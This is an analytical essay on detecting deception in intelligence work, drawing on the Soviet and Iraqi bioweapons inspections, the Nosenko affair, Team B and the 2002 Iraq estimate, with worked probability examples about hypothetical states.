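In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British agencies already had considerable evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program. But David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the inspections that followed, writes that only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get the attention of senior policymakers (Kelly's *The Trilateral Agreement*, 2002). Western leaders and diplomats then raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that the program existed, although Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove he knew of it.

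Gorbachev agreed to let a joint team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The long negotiations over terms gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of certain laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but their superiors promptly contradicted them. Officials at Pasechnik's old institute said its test chambers were for agricultural projects. The visitors could judge these explanations largely because Pasechnik had told them what the rooms were for.

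A second defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Kanatjan Alibekov, had been on the Soviet side during the visits and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the team. In 1992, under American pressure, Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program and that it had continued until March of that year. An agreement that September allowed more visits. At three further sites, inspectors found hardened production buildings, test chambers and safety features far beyond what the current work required. Kelly thinks these findings confirmed the intelligence, but does not call any of them a "smoking gun."

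The military sites never opened, and the talks ended in 1996. Almost everything outsiders know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even its managers lacked clearance for top-level decisions. Important facts therefore remain in dispute. Davis writes that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles with biological warheads ready before 1985, while Leitenberg reports that no evidence of such warheads was found. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the program was purely defensive.

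### Iraq's purchases

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq said its biological work amounted to ten people writing ten research papers. It declared a large plant at Al Hakam to be an animal feed factory. UNSCOM officials suspected the plant from early on, but the Middle East Policy Council reports that they followed many false leads before they could prove anything.

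The breakthrough came from a material balance, in which inspectors add up what a country bought, subtract what is still in storage and what it can show it used, and ask where the rest went. Iraq could falsify its own records but not those of its suppliers, so in December 1994 UNSCOM asked other governments what they knew. According to JTA, a news agency, Israel supplied copies of papers showing that a British company had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria.

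UNSCOM's report of April 1995 (United Nations, 1995) describes how an Iraqi procurement agency imported nearly 39,000 kg of growth medium in 1988, supposedly for diagnosing disease in hospitals. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, and the medium was guaranteed for at most five years, so they could have used only about 1,000 kg before it expired, less than 3% of the shipment. The medium also arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospitals buy small packs because it spoils soon after a pack is opened.

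Inspectors found about 22 tons in storage. Iraq said that it had sent the other 17 tons to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it all and the paperwork. By this account, Iraq had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and had not used the remaining stock to replace the losses. Iraq also called the order a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM had evidence of more bulk purchases in 1989 and 1990.

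The plant also did not fit Iraq's account of it. Iraq said it was to be one of the world's largest factories of its kind, but could produce no public announcement of it. No foreign supplier had visited, and Iraq had given a false destination for equipment it bought for the site. The head of UNSCOM's biological team told The Christian Science Monitor (*The inspections maze*) that the tanks were far too small for a commercial feed producer.

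Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons program. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, left the country, and UNSCOM then received a large cache of documents (United Nations, 1999). Evidence of Iraq's purchases had therefore exposed the program before the best-known insider left, whereas in the Soviet case the insider's account came first. One reason is that Iraq bought its supplies abroad, while Biopreparat could design and build much of what it needed. UNSCOM also had inspection rights that no biological weapons treaty provides, and it still needed four years to obtain Iraq's admission.

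### Which signs of purpose worked

| Sign | Where it was right | Where it misled, or could |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases too large for the declared output | Al Hakam | An honest ordering mistake would look the same |
| Secrecy and unusual security | Al Hakam | Kumchang-ni, an underground site in North Korea |
| Military staff or customers | Biopreparat, whose head was a general | Evans Medical, a British company |
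| Buildings too elaborate for the declared work | Al Hakam and three Soviet plants | Disused American weapons plants |
| Insiders | Pasechnik and Alibekov | The American double agent, and "Curveball" in Iraq |

American intelligence wrongly concluded that Kumchang-ni was a nuclear site after North Korea resumed digging there, according to *Verifying a missile accord with North Korea* (Sigal, 2002). Russia suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax, but the company had only packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Curveball, an Iraqi, told a story about mobile weapons laboratories that reached the CIA through German intelligence. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) traces the story to a rumor. A lack of security also proves little, since Tarmiya, a major site in Iraq's nuclear weapons program, had no security fence, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

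These cases do not give a false-positive rate for any sign, because nobody counted the innocent plants that showed it. The visits of 1991 to 1994 come closest to a test. The American and British teams chose seven Soviet sites, and by Kelly's account all seven had done weapons work. The Soviet Union and then Russia chose eight sites in the United States and Britain, and Kelly reports no current weapons work at any of them.

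The Western teams had chosen their first four sites from Pasechnik's inside knowledge. Moscow seems to have relied mostly on military connections, and at least four of its eight sites had taken part in the American program before 1970. But this is a poor measure of how misleading military connections are, because Moscow wanted return visits partly to make accusations of its own, which it may never have believed, and because Kelly was an inspector for one side.

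A false alarm can do lasting damage. Two of the eight sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject an inspection system for the convention.

### Most dual-use sites are innocent

UNSCOM had to monitor about 80 biological sites in Iraq, including breweries, vaccine plants and hospital laboratories. Suppose Arvia has 80 such sites and two of them do weapons work. Tight security appears at 80% of weapons sites and 10% of the others, while excessive purchases appear at 60% of weapons sites and 1% of the others. The table shows, for each sign, the probability that a site with that sign is a weapons site, both in Arvia and in a larger country where two of 2,000 sites do weapons work.

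| Sign observed | 2 guilty sites in 80 | 2 guilty sites in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tight security | 17% | 0.8% |
| Excessive purchases | 61% | 6% |
| Both | 92% | 32% |

In the larger country, even a site with both signs is probably innocent. The 32% figure also depends on the signs being independent at innocent sites, which is optimistic because a plant that makes vaccines for the army may have both guards and bulk orders. If half of the innocent sites with excessive purchases also have tight security, the probability falls to 9%.

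That still justifies a closer look. Belland would have about eleven sites to check instead of 2,000, although it would miss a site hiding weapons work about half the time. It should treat the result as a list of places to inspect rather than as an accusation.

An insider who names the organization behind hidden weapons work can give analysts reason to suspect all of its institutes. After Pasechnik described Biopreparat, its other institutes were far more suspect than an average Soviet laboratory, even those where nobody had noticed anything odd. If Belland learns that one Arvian vaccine institute hides weapons work, it should next examine the institutes that share its managers, budget or suppliers.

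## Suspecting deception everywhere

After Pasechnik defected, it was reasonable to suspect even the Biopreparat institutes where nobody had noticed anything odd, because an inspection could still have cleared some of them. Suspicion becomes an error when no evidence could reduce it, as when an analyst treats signs of a threat as evidence for it and a lack of signs as evidence that the adversary is hiding it.

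### Why opposite results cannot both raise a belief

Suppose Belland thinks there is a 30% chance that Arvia has a secret weapons program, and is about to search for it. By the rules of probability:

*probability now = (chance of finding traces × probability after finding them) + (chance of finding nothing × probability after finding nothing)*

The present probability is therefore a weighted average of the two probabilities Belland could reach after the search, so it cannot be lower than both. If it is 30% now and finding traces would raise it, finding nothing must lower it. An analyst who expects to say 60% after finding traces and 40% after finding nothing should already be saying at least 40%, or has misjudged one of the results.

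The mistake is tempting because an empty search does support one version of the threat. Suppose again that any Arvian program is equally likely to be well hidden, with a 10% chance of discovery, or badly hidden, with a 90% chance.

| Possibility | Before the search | After finding nothing | After finding traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 70% | 82% | 0% |
| Badly hidden program | 15% | 2% | 90% |
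| Well-hidden program | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Finding nothing makes a well-hidden program slightly more likely, because it nearly rules out a badly hidden one. But the chance that there is any program falls from 30% to 18%. An analyst who has stopped considering the first row, where there is no program, will see only that the program, if it exists, is 90% likely to be well hidden, and will take each empty search as further proof of Arvia's skill at hiding it.

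Deception can also reverse the meaning of a sign, as when Arvia hides its real landing craft and displays idle ones. But if Belland finds an empty port alarming because Arvia may be hiding its craft, it must find a full port reassuring.

### Golitsyn, Nosenko and the master plot

For about twenty years until 1974, James Angleton headed the CIA's counterintelligence staff, which looked for hostile spies and double agents. He had good reason to worry about Soviet deception. Kim Philby and George Blake had spied for Moscow inside British intelligence, and another Soviet agent, Heinz Felfe, had become deputy head of counterintelligence against the Soviets in the West German service. Some CIA officers believed that the Soviet Union had sacrificed valuable operations so that Felfe could expose them and win promotion. The CIA's *The Monster Plot* (1976), a critical internal review of what followed,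 accepts that this theory had some substance.

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, convinced Angleton that the KGB was running an enormous program to mislead the West. Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, offered information to the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and defected in February 1964. Nosenko said that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had killed President Kennedy less than three months earlier, so Nosenko's honesty mattered a great deal. Angleton and senior officers in the CIA's Soviet division decided that the KGB had sent him to discredit Golitsyn. The CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years and tried to make him confess, but he never did.

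One of the officers, Tennent Bagley, called their method "mirror reading." Its effects are clearest in a dispute about Nosenko's schooldays. Nikolay Artamonov, a Soviet naval officer who had defected in 1959, recognized Nosenko's photograph and said they had gone to school together in Leningrad. Some of his details contradicted Nosenko's, which the interrogators took as a sign that Nosenko was lying. But they also found it suspicious that the two men's schooling was so similar. They wrote that Artamonov might be supporting Nosenko on KGB orders, under a plan that had gone wrong because of "crossed signals."

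The rule about opposite results applies here too. Suppose two honest schoolmates would agree on 80% of such details twenty years later. A theory of coordinated lying can predict more agreement than that or more disagreement, but not both, because the two must add up to 100%.

The officers treated potential recruits the same way. In 1964 Nosenko suggested that the CIA approach his friend Vladimir Suslov, a Soviet official at the United Nations. Other sources had also indicated that Suslov might be open to recruitment. A division memorandum described this as "supporting our suspicion that he is being offered to us."

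Much of the evidence that Nosenko had lied came from the CIA's own mistakes. Bagley, whose Russian was only fair, wrote notes on the first meetings, and a colleague relied on them when dictating English "transcripts" of the tapes. A later list of the major errors ran to 35 pages. Interrogators accused Nosenko of falsely claiming to have attended the Frunze Naval Academy, but he had said that he attended a preparatory school also named after Frunze.

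The case also produced the false confirmation that Grabo warned about. In late 1964 a CIA psychiatrist called Nosenko's disregard for the truth remarkable. Twelve years later he agreed that his judgments had depended heavily on what the Soviet division told him. His opinion had largely repeated the officers' view, although it had seemed to be separate support for it.

Most seriously, the theory "shattered the whole basis for confirmation," in the words of the CIA review. If Moscow may control every source, no source can independently confirm another. Angleton told people outside the CIA that Oleg Penkovsky was a Soviet provocation while Penkovsky was giving the agency some of its best intelligence on Soviet forces. He also believed that the KGB had staged the split between the Soviet Union and China.

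The damage to CIA operations is hard to measure. Nosenko provided about 238 leads to Americans who had interested the KGB, and one of them exposed Robert Johnson, an army sergeant who was giving the Soviet Union secret documents from a courier station near Paris. But officers were reluctant to use his suggestions for recruiting Soviet officials. In 1968 the agency's inspector general attributed the Soviet division's problems to its preoccupation with Nosenko, and said that the division's papers portrayed Soviet intelligence as "practically never missing a trick." The review did not cover most of the cases that the theory might have affected, for lack of time, and said that nobody knew how many more agents the CIA might otherwise have gained.

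The reviewers were CIA veterans who plainly disliked the theory. The CIA and the FBI had both accepted Nosenko as genuine by the end of the 1960s, but Bagley argued in a 2007 book that he was a plant. Even if Bagley was right, Artamonov's agreement and disagreement could not both have been evidence for that claim.

The theory also made it harder for the CIA to study real deception. Bruce writes that in the early 1980s senior operations officers, still recovering from the Angleton years, were "fiercely unsympathetic to claims of strategic deception." They saw such deception as an imagined threat that had already damaged their work. At the time, the Soviet Union was disguising its wartime command posts outside Moscow as research facilities.

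### Team B and the missing submarine detectors

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let panels of outside experts write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known panel, usually called Team B, which studied Soviet aims.

Team B accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The criticism was fair, because Sherman Kent's office had made a similar mistake about Cuba, and during the 1960s the agencies had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

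Team B's own reasoning was weaker where it had no evidence. Navies mostly find submarines by sound, but the Soviet Union had put a lot of research into other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake. The panel knew of no such system in service. It found this hard to understand given the size of the research effort, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some. The lack of evidence should have made deployment seem less likely, though perhaps only slightly if the equipment was easy to hide. The panel gave too little weight to the possibility that the research had not produced anything that worked well.

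According to later accounts, the Soviet navy fitted wake sensors to some of its submarines, but there is no good evidence that the sensors ever put American missile submarines in serious danger. Team B's suspicion may therefore have been partly correct, but the argument for it was bad whether or not the suspicion was correct.

Some of the panel's other claims were easier to test. It said that the Soviet Union might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but analysts could count the bombers, and the actual number was about 235. Failing to find a submarine detector could not disprove the panel's claim about one, because the panel had already counted that failure as evidence for it.

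### Iraq's missing weapons

American analysts had better reasons to distrust Iraq than Team B had to believe in hidden submarine detectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than the agencies had thought. Iraq then denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when its purchases of growth medium helped expose the program. The inspectors left in December 1998, and nobody replaced them for almost four years. Analysts could reasonably have started with a high estimate, perhaps 80%, that Iraq still had banned weapons.

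In October 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, written in about three weeks at the request of senators. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They added that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's weapons programs because Iraq hid them so well. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and secretly destroyed its chemical weapons that year.

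A commission appointed by President George W. Bush reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, assuming that Iraq had weapons and looking for evidence that it did not. When they found little evidence of weapons, they attributed this to Iraqi concealment, and they tended to dismiss information that contradicted their view.

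The assumption also affected how analysts read photographs. In 2002 they saw a certain type of tanker truck more often at sites they already suspected, and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. The commission pointed out that satellites had started photographing those sites more often. If trucks are present on one day in ten, ten photographs will show them about once and thirty about three times, even though nothing on the ground has changed.

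Analysts gave some evidence much less weight than it deserved. Hussein Kamal, whose defection in 1995 led to the release of many Iraqi documents, also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. American officials often cited his defection as proof of Iraqi concealment but said much less about this statement.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made more than 700 inspections before the invasion. They found missiles that could fly somewhat farther than the UN allowed and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles or active programs. If such a search had a 60% chance of finding weapons that existed, an analyst who had thought it 80% likely that Iraq had them should have lowered that estimate to about 62%. If the search had an 80% chance, the estimate should have fallen to about 44%. The inspectors also visited sites that intelligence agencies had recommended.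 Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later said that only three of these sites had yielded anything, and none had contained weapons of mass destruction. Those results should also have reduced confidence in the agencies' sources.

Saddam Hussein's behavior made it harder to see that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. In American custody in 2004, he told an FBI interviewer that he had feared revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran more than he feared the American reaction to his refusal to admit inspectors. A 2006 US military study based on interviews and captured records reported that he had also worried that Israel might attack if he openly admitted having no such weapons. But he also wanted economic sanctions lifted, so he needed the United Nations to believe that he had disarmed.

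By late 2002 Saddam Hussein had decided to cooperate more fully, and officials began removing traces of the old programs. American intelligence intercepted an order to stop mentioning "nerve agents" in radio instructions, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations as evidence of concealment. The 2006 study concluded that the order was part of an attempt to comply. Iraq would have been about as likely to issue it whether it was concealing weapons or complying, so the intercept was of little use in distinguishing the two.

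Analysts had mostly considered whether Iraq was hiding weapons or was openly disarmed. They paid little attention to the possibility that it had no weapons but behaved as though it might. This would belong in the first row of the table above.

### Real plans taken for plants

Suspicion can also lead people to reject a genuine warning. In a small sample of captured plans, Whaley found that recipients dismissed four of five genuine leaks as plants but believed all five planted documents.

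If recipients had believed six of the ten documents at random, the chance of such a lopsided result would have been 1 in 42. But the sample may not be typical. When a government believes a genuine leak and prepares for the attack, the enemy may cancel it, leaving no battle for historians to record. Planted documents that fool nobody are also easily forgotten.

There is still good reason to expect that a genuine document can look less convincing than a planted one. Someone who plants a document works hard to make it fit what the target believes and turn up in a plausible way, but nobody does this for a document that an officer loses by accident.

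On 10 January 1940, a German major named Erich Hoenmanns got lost in fog and crash-landed in neutral Belgium, near the village of Malines-sur-Meuse. He had apparently cut off the fuel by moving the wrong lever. His passenger, Major Helmuth Reinberger, was carrying plans to invade Belgium and the Netherlands. Reinberger tried to burn them with a lighter that did not work, then with a match borrowed from a farmhand, and finally in a stove at the guardhouse where the Belgians were questioning him.

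The Belgians suspected a trick at first, but the surviving pages agreed with an earlier warning from Italy's foreign minister. The Belgians also tested the pages by letting Reinberger meet the German attachés and secretly recording the conversation. Reinberger assured them that he had burned the papers too badly for anyone to read. A man delivering planted documents would have had little reason to say this in private, unless he had guessed that the Belgians were listening.

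Belgium recalled 80,000 soldiers from leave. The Dutch commander, Izaak Reijnders, told a Belgian attaché that he did not believe the warning at all. The Belgians had not told him where it came from, so he could not assess it well. The French head of military intelligence was skeptical too, although his commander moved troops toward the border. This mixed response shows how much judgment goes into a count like Whaley's.

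The attack did not come that week, mainly because of snow and because Belgium and the Netherlands were on alert. When the Germans invaded in May, they had changed the plan and made their main thrust through the Ardennes, far to the south. Historians disagree about whether the crash caused the change, but in February Hitler said that the captured papers had convinced his enemies that he wanted only the Dutch and Belgian coasts. The documents were genuine but had become misleading by May, so confirming that a captured plan is real does not show that the enemy will still follow it.

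### What separates caution from error

Analysts can guard against an untestable belief by writing down, before a search, which results would make them less suspicious and by roughly how much. In late 2002 the agencies could have listed the Iraqi sites they thought most likely to hold weapons and stated what they would conclude if inspectors found nothing at most of them. They could still have argued afterward that Iraq had moved the weapons, but they would have had to present that as a new claim needing its own evidence.

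It also helps to ask what the adversary would have to give up to carry out a deception. Suppose CIA officers had thought it equally likely that Nosenko was genuine or a plant. Suppose too that a genuine officer in his position would have had a 50% chance of exposing a productive spy like Johnson, while the KGB would have allowed a plant to do so only 10% of the time. The lead to Johnson would have lowered the chance that Nosenko was a plant from 50% to 17%. Anyone impressed by the Felfe case might have raised the 10% to 40%, but even then the lead would have counted slightly in Nosenko's favor.

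The same standards should apply to every source. Golitsyn's claims were the main support for the theory, yet the CIA accepted him as genuine within weeks. Before his lie-detector test, officials told the examiner not to reveal any doubts about him, even if the results showed that he was lying.

Analysts can remain suspicious and still admit uncertainty. In the 2002 estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau said that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire related capabilities, but that the evidence for a comprehensive program was not compelling. The bureau did not treat gaps in the evidence as proof of concealment. It was less careful about chemical and biological weapons, where it did not dissent from the main judgments.

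A government can also take precautions against a threat without exaggerating how likely it is. Belgium did not need to be certain that Reinberger's papers were genuine before recalling its soldiers, because leaving the border weakly defended would have been far worse than a false alarm. Even a 44% chance that Iraq had banned weapons would have been ample reason to continue the inspections, and each further month would have made the estimate more accurate.

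## Methods for detecting deception

Analysts who took the Soviet exercises of 1968 at face value were too trusting, while CIA officers who suspected the KGB was behind every defector were too suspicious. Becoming more or less suspicious in general only replaces one mistake with the other, so intelligence services have looked for methods of detecting deception that depend on the evidence in each case.

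### Independent channels

R. V. Jones, the British scientist who tracked Germany's V-2 rocket during the Second World War, compared an intelligence service to a head that learns about the world by sight, sound, smell and touch. He told a CIA audience in 1993, in *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, that a deceiver tries to block some of these channels and send false but consistent signals through the others. He advised opening as many channels as possible and making each one more sophisticated, since a better sensor may detect a fake that a crude one misses.

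Suppose Arvia moors dummy landing craft opposite West, and Belland checks them with photographs, heat sensors and radio intercepts. On each check, something looks wrong 30% of the time if the craft are dummies and 10% of the time if they are real. Real craft might look wrong because their engines are cold that day, for example.

| Checks on which something looks wrong | If the craft are dummies | If they are real | Likelihood ratio for dummies |
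|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 73% | 0.5 |
| One | 44% | 24% | 1.8 |
| Two | 19% | 3% | 7 |
| Three | 3% | 0.1% | 27 |

An odd result on one of the three checks is weak evidence of a fake, because real fleets sometimes look odd too, but odd results on two are strong evidence. Better sensors also help. If each check independently caught 60% of dummies, about 6% of dummies would pass all three.

These figures assume that the channels are independent. The German spies in Britain whom the British controlled were a single channel, however many of them reported. Jones also warned that a source who has heard too much about what the service already knows may start to color reports to match. Technology can also link channels. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) describes emitters that disguise a vehicle or aircraft in several parts of the spectrum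 at once, which might make a bomber look like an unarmed cargo plane to an array of sensors. Belland would gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as fuel deliveries, than from another sensor that the same device could fool.

It is especially hard for an adversary to plant false evidence in a channel it does not know about. By December 1943, six months before the first V-1s hit London, Jones had established that Germany was developing the weapon, a pilotless flying bomb. The American chiefs of staff suspected that the Germans had invented the threat to distract the Allies from the Normandy landings, and sent H. P. Robertson, a Princeton mathematician, to examine the evidence. By Jones's account, Robertson accepted it within an hour. Jones had been getting decoded German messages about the weapon's trials, and the Germans, who trusted their cipher, had little reason to plant a story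 in them.

Jones treated scientific experts as one more channel, usually reliable but not the final authority. British chemical warfare experts dismissed reports of German nerve gas, probably because they did not know the materials. British rocket experts expected the V-2 to carry a warhead of 5 to 10 tons, but decoded messages helped Jones show that the warhead weighed about one ton. An analyst who rejects a report because experts call it impossible may therefore be rejecting a true report.

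### Looking for what does not fit

Whaley and Jeffrey Busby started from the idea that a fake must differ from the real thing in some way, so in theory somebody can always detect it. They compared 46 kinds of people who detect deception in their work and concluded that nearly all used the same general procedures, which combined logic with intuition. They also thought people could learn most of these skills.

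Even if the theory is right, the analyst may not be able to see the difference. Honest behavior also contains many incongruities. Nosenko's interrogators, for example, mistook their own transcription errors for his lies. An incongruity is most useful when it suggests something specific that the adversary might be hiding, which the analyst can then look for by other means.

Comparing satellite photographs over time exposed the underground Soviet command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo. The Soviet Union had been building deep facilities of this kind since the late 1940s, and these two looked like research centers from above. In the early 1980s the US Air Force's Special Studies Group searched ten years of photographs for anomalies and changes. Bruce writes that only this persistent work revealed what the sites were for. The discovery alarmed the Reagan White House because it suggested that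 Soviet leaders were preparing to direct a long nuclear war.

Comparing observations of a site over a long period works because a disguise has to hold for as long as the site exists. If Arvia's fake laboratory had a 10% chance each year of showing something that no laboratory would need, the chance of at least one slip in ten years would be 65%. But the method is too slow to warn of an attack that takes weeks to prepare. An adversary who expects it can also plan for it, as the Indian crews at Pokhran did by parking their machines in the same places each dawn.

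In March 1990 a fire seemed to have put a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta out of action, and American intelligence reported the fire as real. An analyst who had just taken a CIA course on deception worked out that the Libyans had staged it. They had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tires to make smoke and sent ambulances to suggest casualties, but the plant was intact. The analyst used a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, which compares explanations by the evidence against each. The technique has had mixed results in experiments.

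The Rabta case is good evidence that an analyst who asks the right question can overturn an accepted report. It is weaker evidence that the course works, because nobody knows how many graduates missed deceptions or saw them where there were none. Bruce, who recounts the case, helped teach the first class.

### Checklists

American analysts also learn a checklist with four parts. India's concealment of its 1998 tests shows how it works.

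| Part | What the analyst asks | India in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | Would the adversary gain from deceiving us, and could it? | It wanted to avoid American pressure, knew what satellites had seen in 1995, and had an army regiment at the site |
| Past practice | Has it done this before? | In 1996 it had put a device down a shaft without American intelligence noticing |
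| Manipulability of sources | Could it control or influence what our sources report? | It could predict the satellites and leave its own diplomats uninformed |
| Evaluation of evidence | Do the reports agree, and is anything missing? | Photographs and assurances suggested calm, but Vajpayee's order to test in 1996 did not |

The first part is rarely conclusive, because almost every serious adversary has a motive and some means to deceive. It helps analysts estimate the probability of deception before the evidence comes in, but it does not show that a particular report is false. Iraq in 2002 would have met every test in the first two rows, yet it had no stockpiles to hide.

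Past practice is a poor guide to an adversary who has saved a trusted channel for one important lie, as the Soviet Union did with its ambassador in 1962. Knowledge of past practice also goes out of date. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws on the war in Ukraine, lists faster adaptation among the trends changing military deception.

The question about sources is probably the most useful, because it has different answers for different sources. Asking it in 1998 would have led analysts to give less weight to photographs of a quiet test site and to the assurances of Indian diplomats. They would not have changed the weight they gave Vajpayee's earlier order, since India could not have staged it to mislead anyone about a test two years later.

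*Deception Recognition* (McPherson, 2010), a student paper at the US Naval War College, describes a longer procedure from a government course on deception. Analysts begin with an anomaly or with the adversary's history. They judge whether deception is plausible and feasible, examine their own biases, and work out how this adversary would carry it out. They then choose and apply an analytic technique, collect any missing evidence, and combine the results. Finally, they rate deception as highly likely, likely or not likely. McPherson reports that the procedure has succeeded at the strategic level, but gives no example.

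Military commanders had less guidance on detecting deception. McPherson found that the American manual on military deception had a paragraph headed "Detection of Adversary Deception" that did not explain how to do so. McPherson proposed that commands facing practiced deceivers set up a team of three or four people from intelligence, operations and planning.

### Biases that deceivers exploit

A checklist still relies on the judgment of the person filling it in. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, drew on psychological experiments to explain why that judgment favors the deceiver. He focused on errors that come from how people process information rather than from laziness or self-interest.

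People are bad at noticing what is missing. In one experiment, researchers gave one group a complete diagram of the ways a system could fail and another group a diagram with branches left out. The second group largely overlooked the gaps, even though the missing items should have been easy to recognize. A deceiver can therefore often get away with leaving something out. Heuer recommends asking what a real plan would make visible, how likely the watcher would be to see it, and what to conclude if it has not appeared.

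People also treat fairly reliable evidence as certain. If Belland's conclusion depends on three independent reports, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. An analyst who accepts each report as fact will be far too confident.

False evidence can keep its influence after people learn that it is false. In one experiment, subjects tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and then received fictitious scores. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were fictitious, the subjects' opinions of their own ability still reflected them. British intelligence had a similar experience during the Second World War, when it tried to discredit one of the German agents it controlled so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans kept believing the agent was loyal, however blatantly he misbehaved.

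Heuer doubted that two common remedies, collecting more information and telling analysts to be alert to deception, would help much. More information tends to raise analysts' confidence more than their accuracy, because they fit it into what they already think. Telling them to be alert can make things worse, because an analyst who distrusts all the evidence has to fall back on expectations and will probably reject the reports that contradict them. Those reports are the true ones if the deceiver is exploiting the analyst's expectations.

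Alertness to deception can also cause false alarms, because deception is an appealing explanation for events that may be due to accident or confusion. In November 1977, four years after Egypt's surprise attack, President Sadat announced that he would visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged the visit was most likely a cover for another attack. Sadat came, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

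Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks and proposed giving current reports of military preparations more weight relative to long-held assumptions about what an enemy wants. In all five cases the assumptions had prevailed and were wrong. Heuer agreed that people usually change their minds too slowly, but pointed out that Ben-Zvi had not studied cases in which officials rightly dismissed alarming reports. A rule based only on surprises will produce more false alarms, and the five cases cannot show how many.

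Heuer proposed listing several explanations at the start, some involving deception and some not, and asking how well each piece of evidence distinguishes among them.

### Deception as a third hypothesis

Suppose Belland thinks there is a 5% chance that Arvia is preparing an open attack, a 5% chance that it is preparing an attack disguised as something else, and a 90% chance that it is preparing neither. Giving the two kinds of attack equal odds is reasonable if about half of attacks involve deception, which is near the top of Skeffington's range. Arvia then announces an exercise and later calls up its reserves.

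| | Open attack | Disguised attack | No attack | Total chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| *Chance of announcing an exercise* | *10%* | *90%* | *50%* | |
| After the announcement | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| *Chance of calling up reserves* | *80%* | *60%* | *5%* | |
| After the call-up | 7.5% | 50.5% | 42% | 58% |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the chance of seeing the evidence in that case, then rescaled so that the row adds up to 100%. The announcement makes an open attack less likely and a disguised one more likely by the same amount, so the total probability of attack does not change.

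An analyst who assumes that any attack would be open starts with the same 10% estimate, but lowers it to 2% after the announcement and raises it to only 26% after the call-up. American analysts who accepted the Soviet announcements in 1968 were in a similar position. They could have avoided the error by giving deception even a 5% chance, which would have stopped the announcements from reassuring them.

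Setting the chance of deception too high causes the opposite problem. If Belland starts with a 40% chance of a disguised attack and a 5% chance of an open one, the announcement alone raises the total chance of attack from 45% to 57%, and the call-up raises it to 94%. If Belland mobilizes whenever the total passes 50%, it will mobilize every time Arvia announces an exercise, which happens in half of all peaceful periods. This reasoning is still better than Angleton's, because the absence of both signs would lower the total to about 9%.

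The result also depends on how often real exercises involve reservists. The 5% chance of a call-up in peacetime may be too low once Arvia has announced an exercise. If the right figure is 20%, the final probability of attack falls from 58% to 26%. Egypt called up reservists about twenty times in 1973, so an Israeli analyst would have had to use a high figure and look for other evidence, such as the departure of the Soviet families.

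### Building a counter-deception staff, twice

Comparing several explanations for every report takes time, and an analyst who has held one view for years may struggle to make the best case for another. Heuer therefore suggested that agencies might set up a small staff to examine possible deception in large, complicated questions, such as whether the Soviet Union was misleading the United States about its missiles.

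The CIA created a group of this kind in 1982 under William Casey, the director of central intelligence, who had been fascinated by deception since serving in wartime intelligence. The group had fewer than ten analysts. The next year President Reagan ordered the agencies to assign people to study Soviet camouflage, concealment and deception. In 1984 about 75 officials and experts spent two days arguing over whether the Soviet Union practiced strategic deception against the United States. Bruce, who wrote a report on the meeting for Casey, thought it changed few minds, if any. The meeting did lead to the seven-day course that Heuer helped to teach and the Rabta analyst later took.

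Casey left in January 1987, and his successors had other priorities. The CIA soon broke up the group and dropped the course after about six years. When James Woolsey became director in 1993, he compared this to a navy that did not teach its sailors to swim. He ordered the agencies to rebuild the work under a new committee, with support from Congress. In 1998 the committee's chairman completed an estimate of how well ten countries could hide things from American intelligence or mislead it. A graduate program trained more than 750 people between 2002 and 2015, but by Bruce's account the rest of the effort was already declining soon after the attacks of September 2001.

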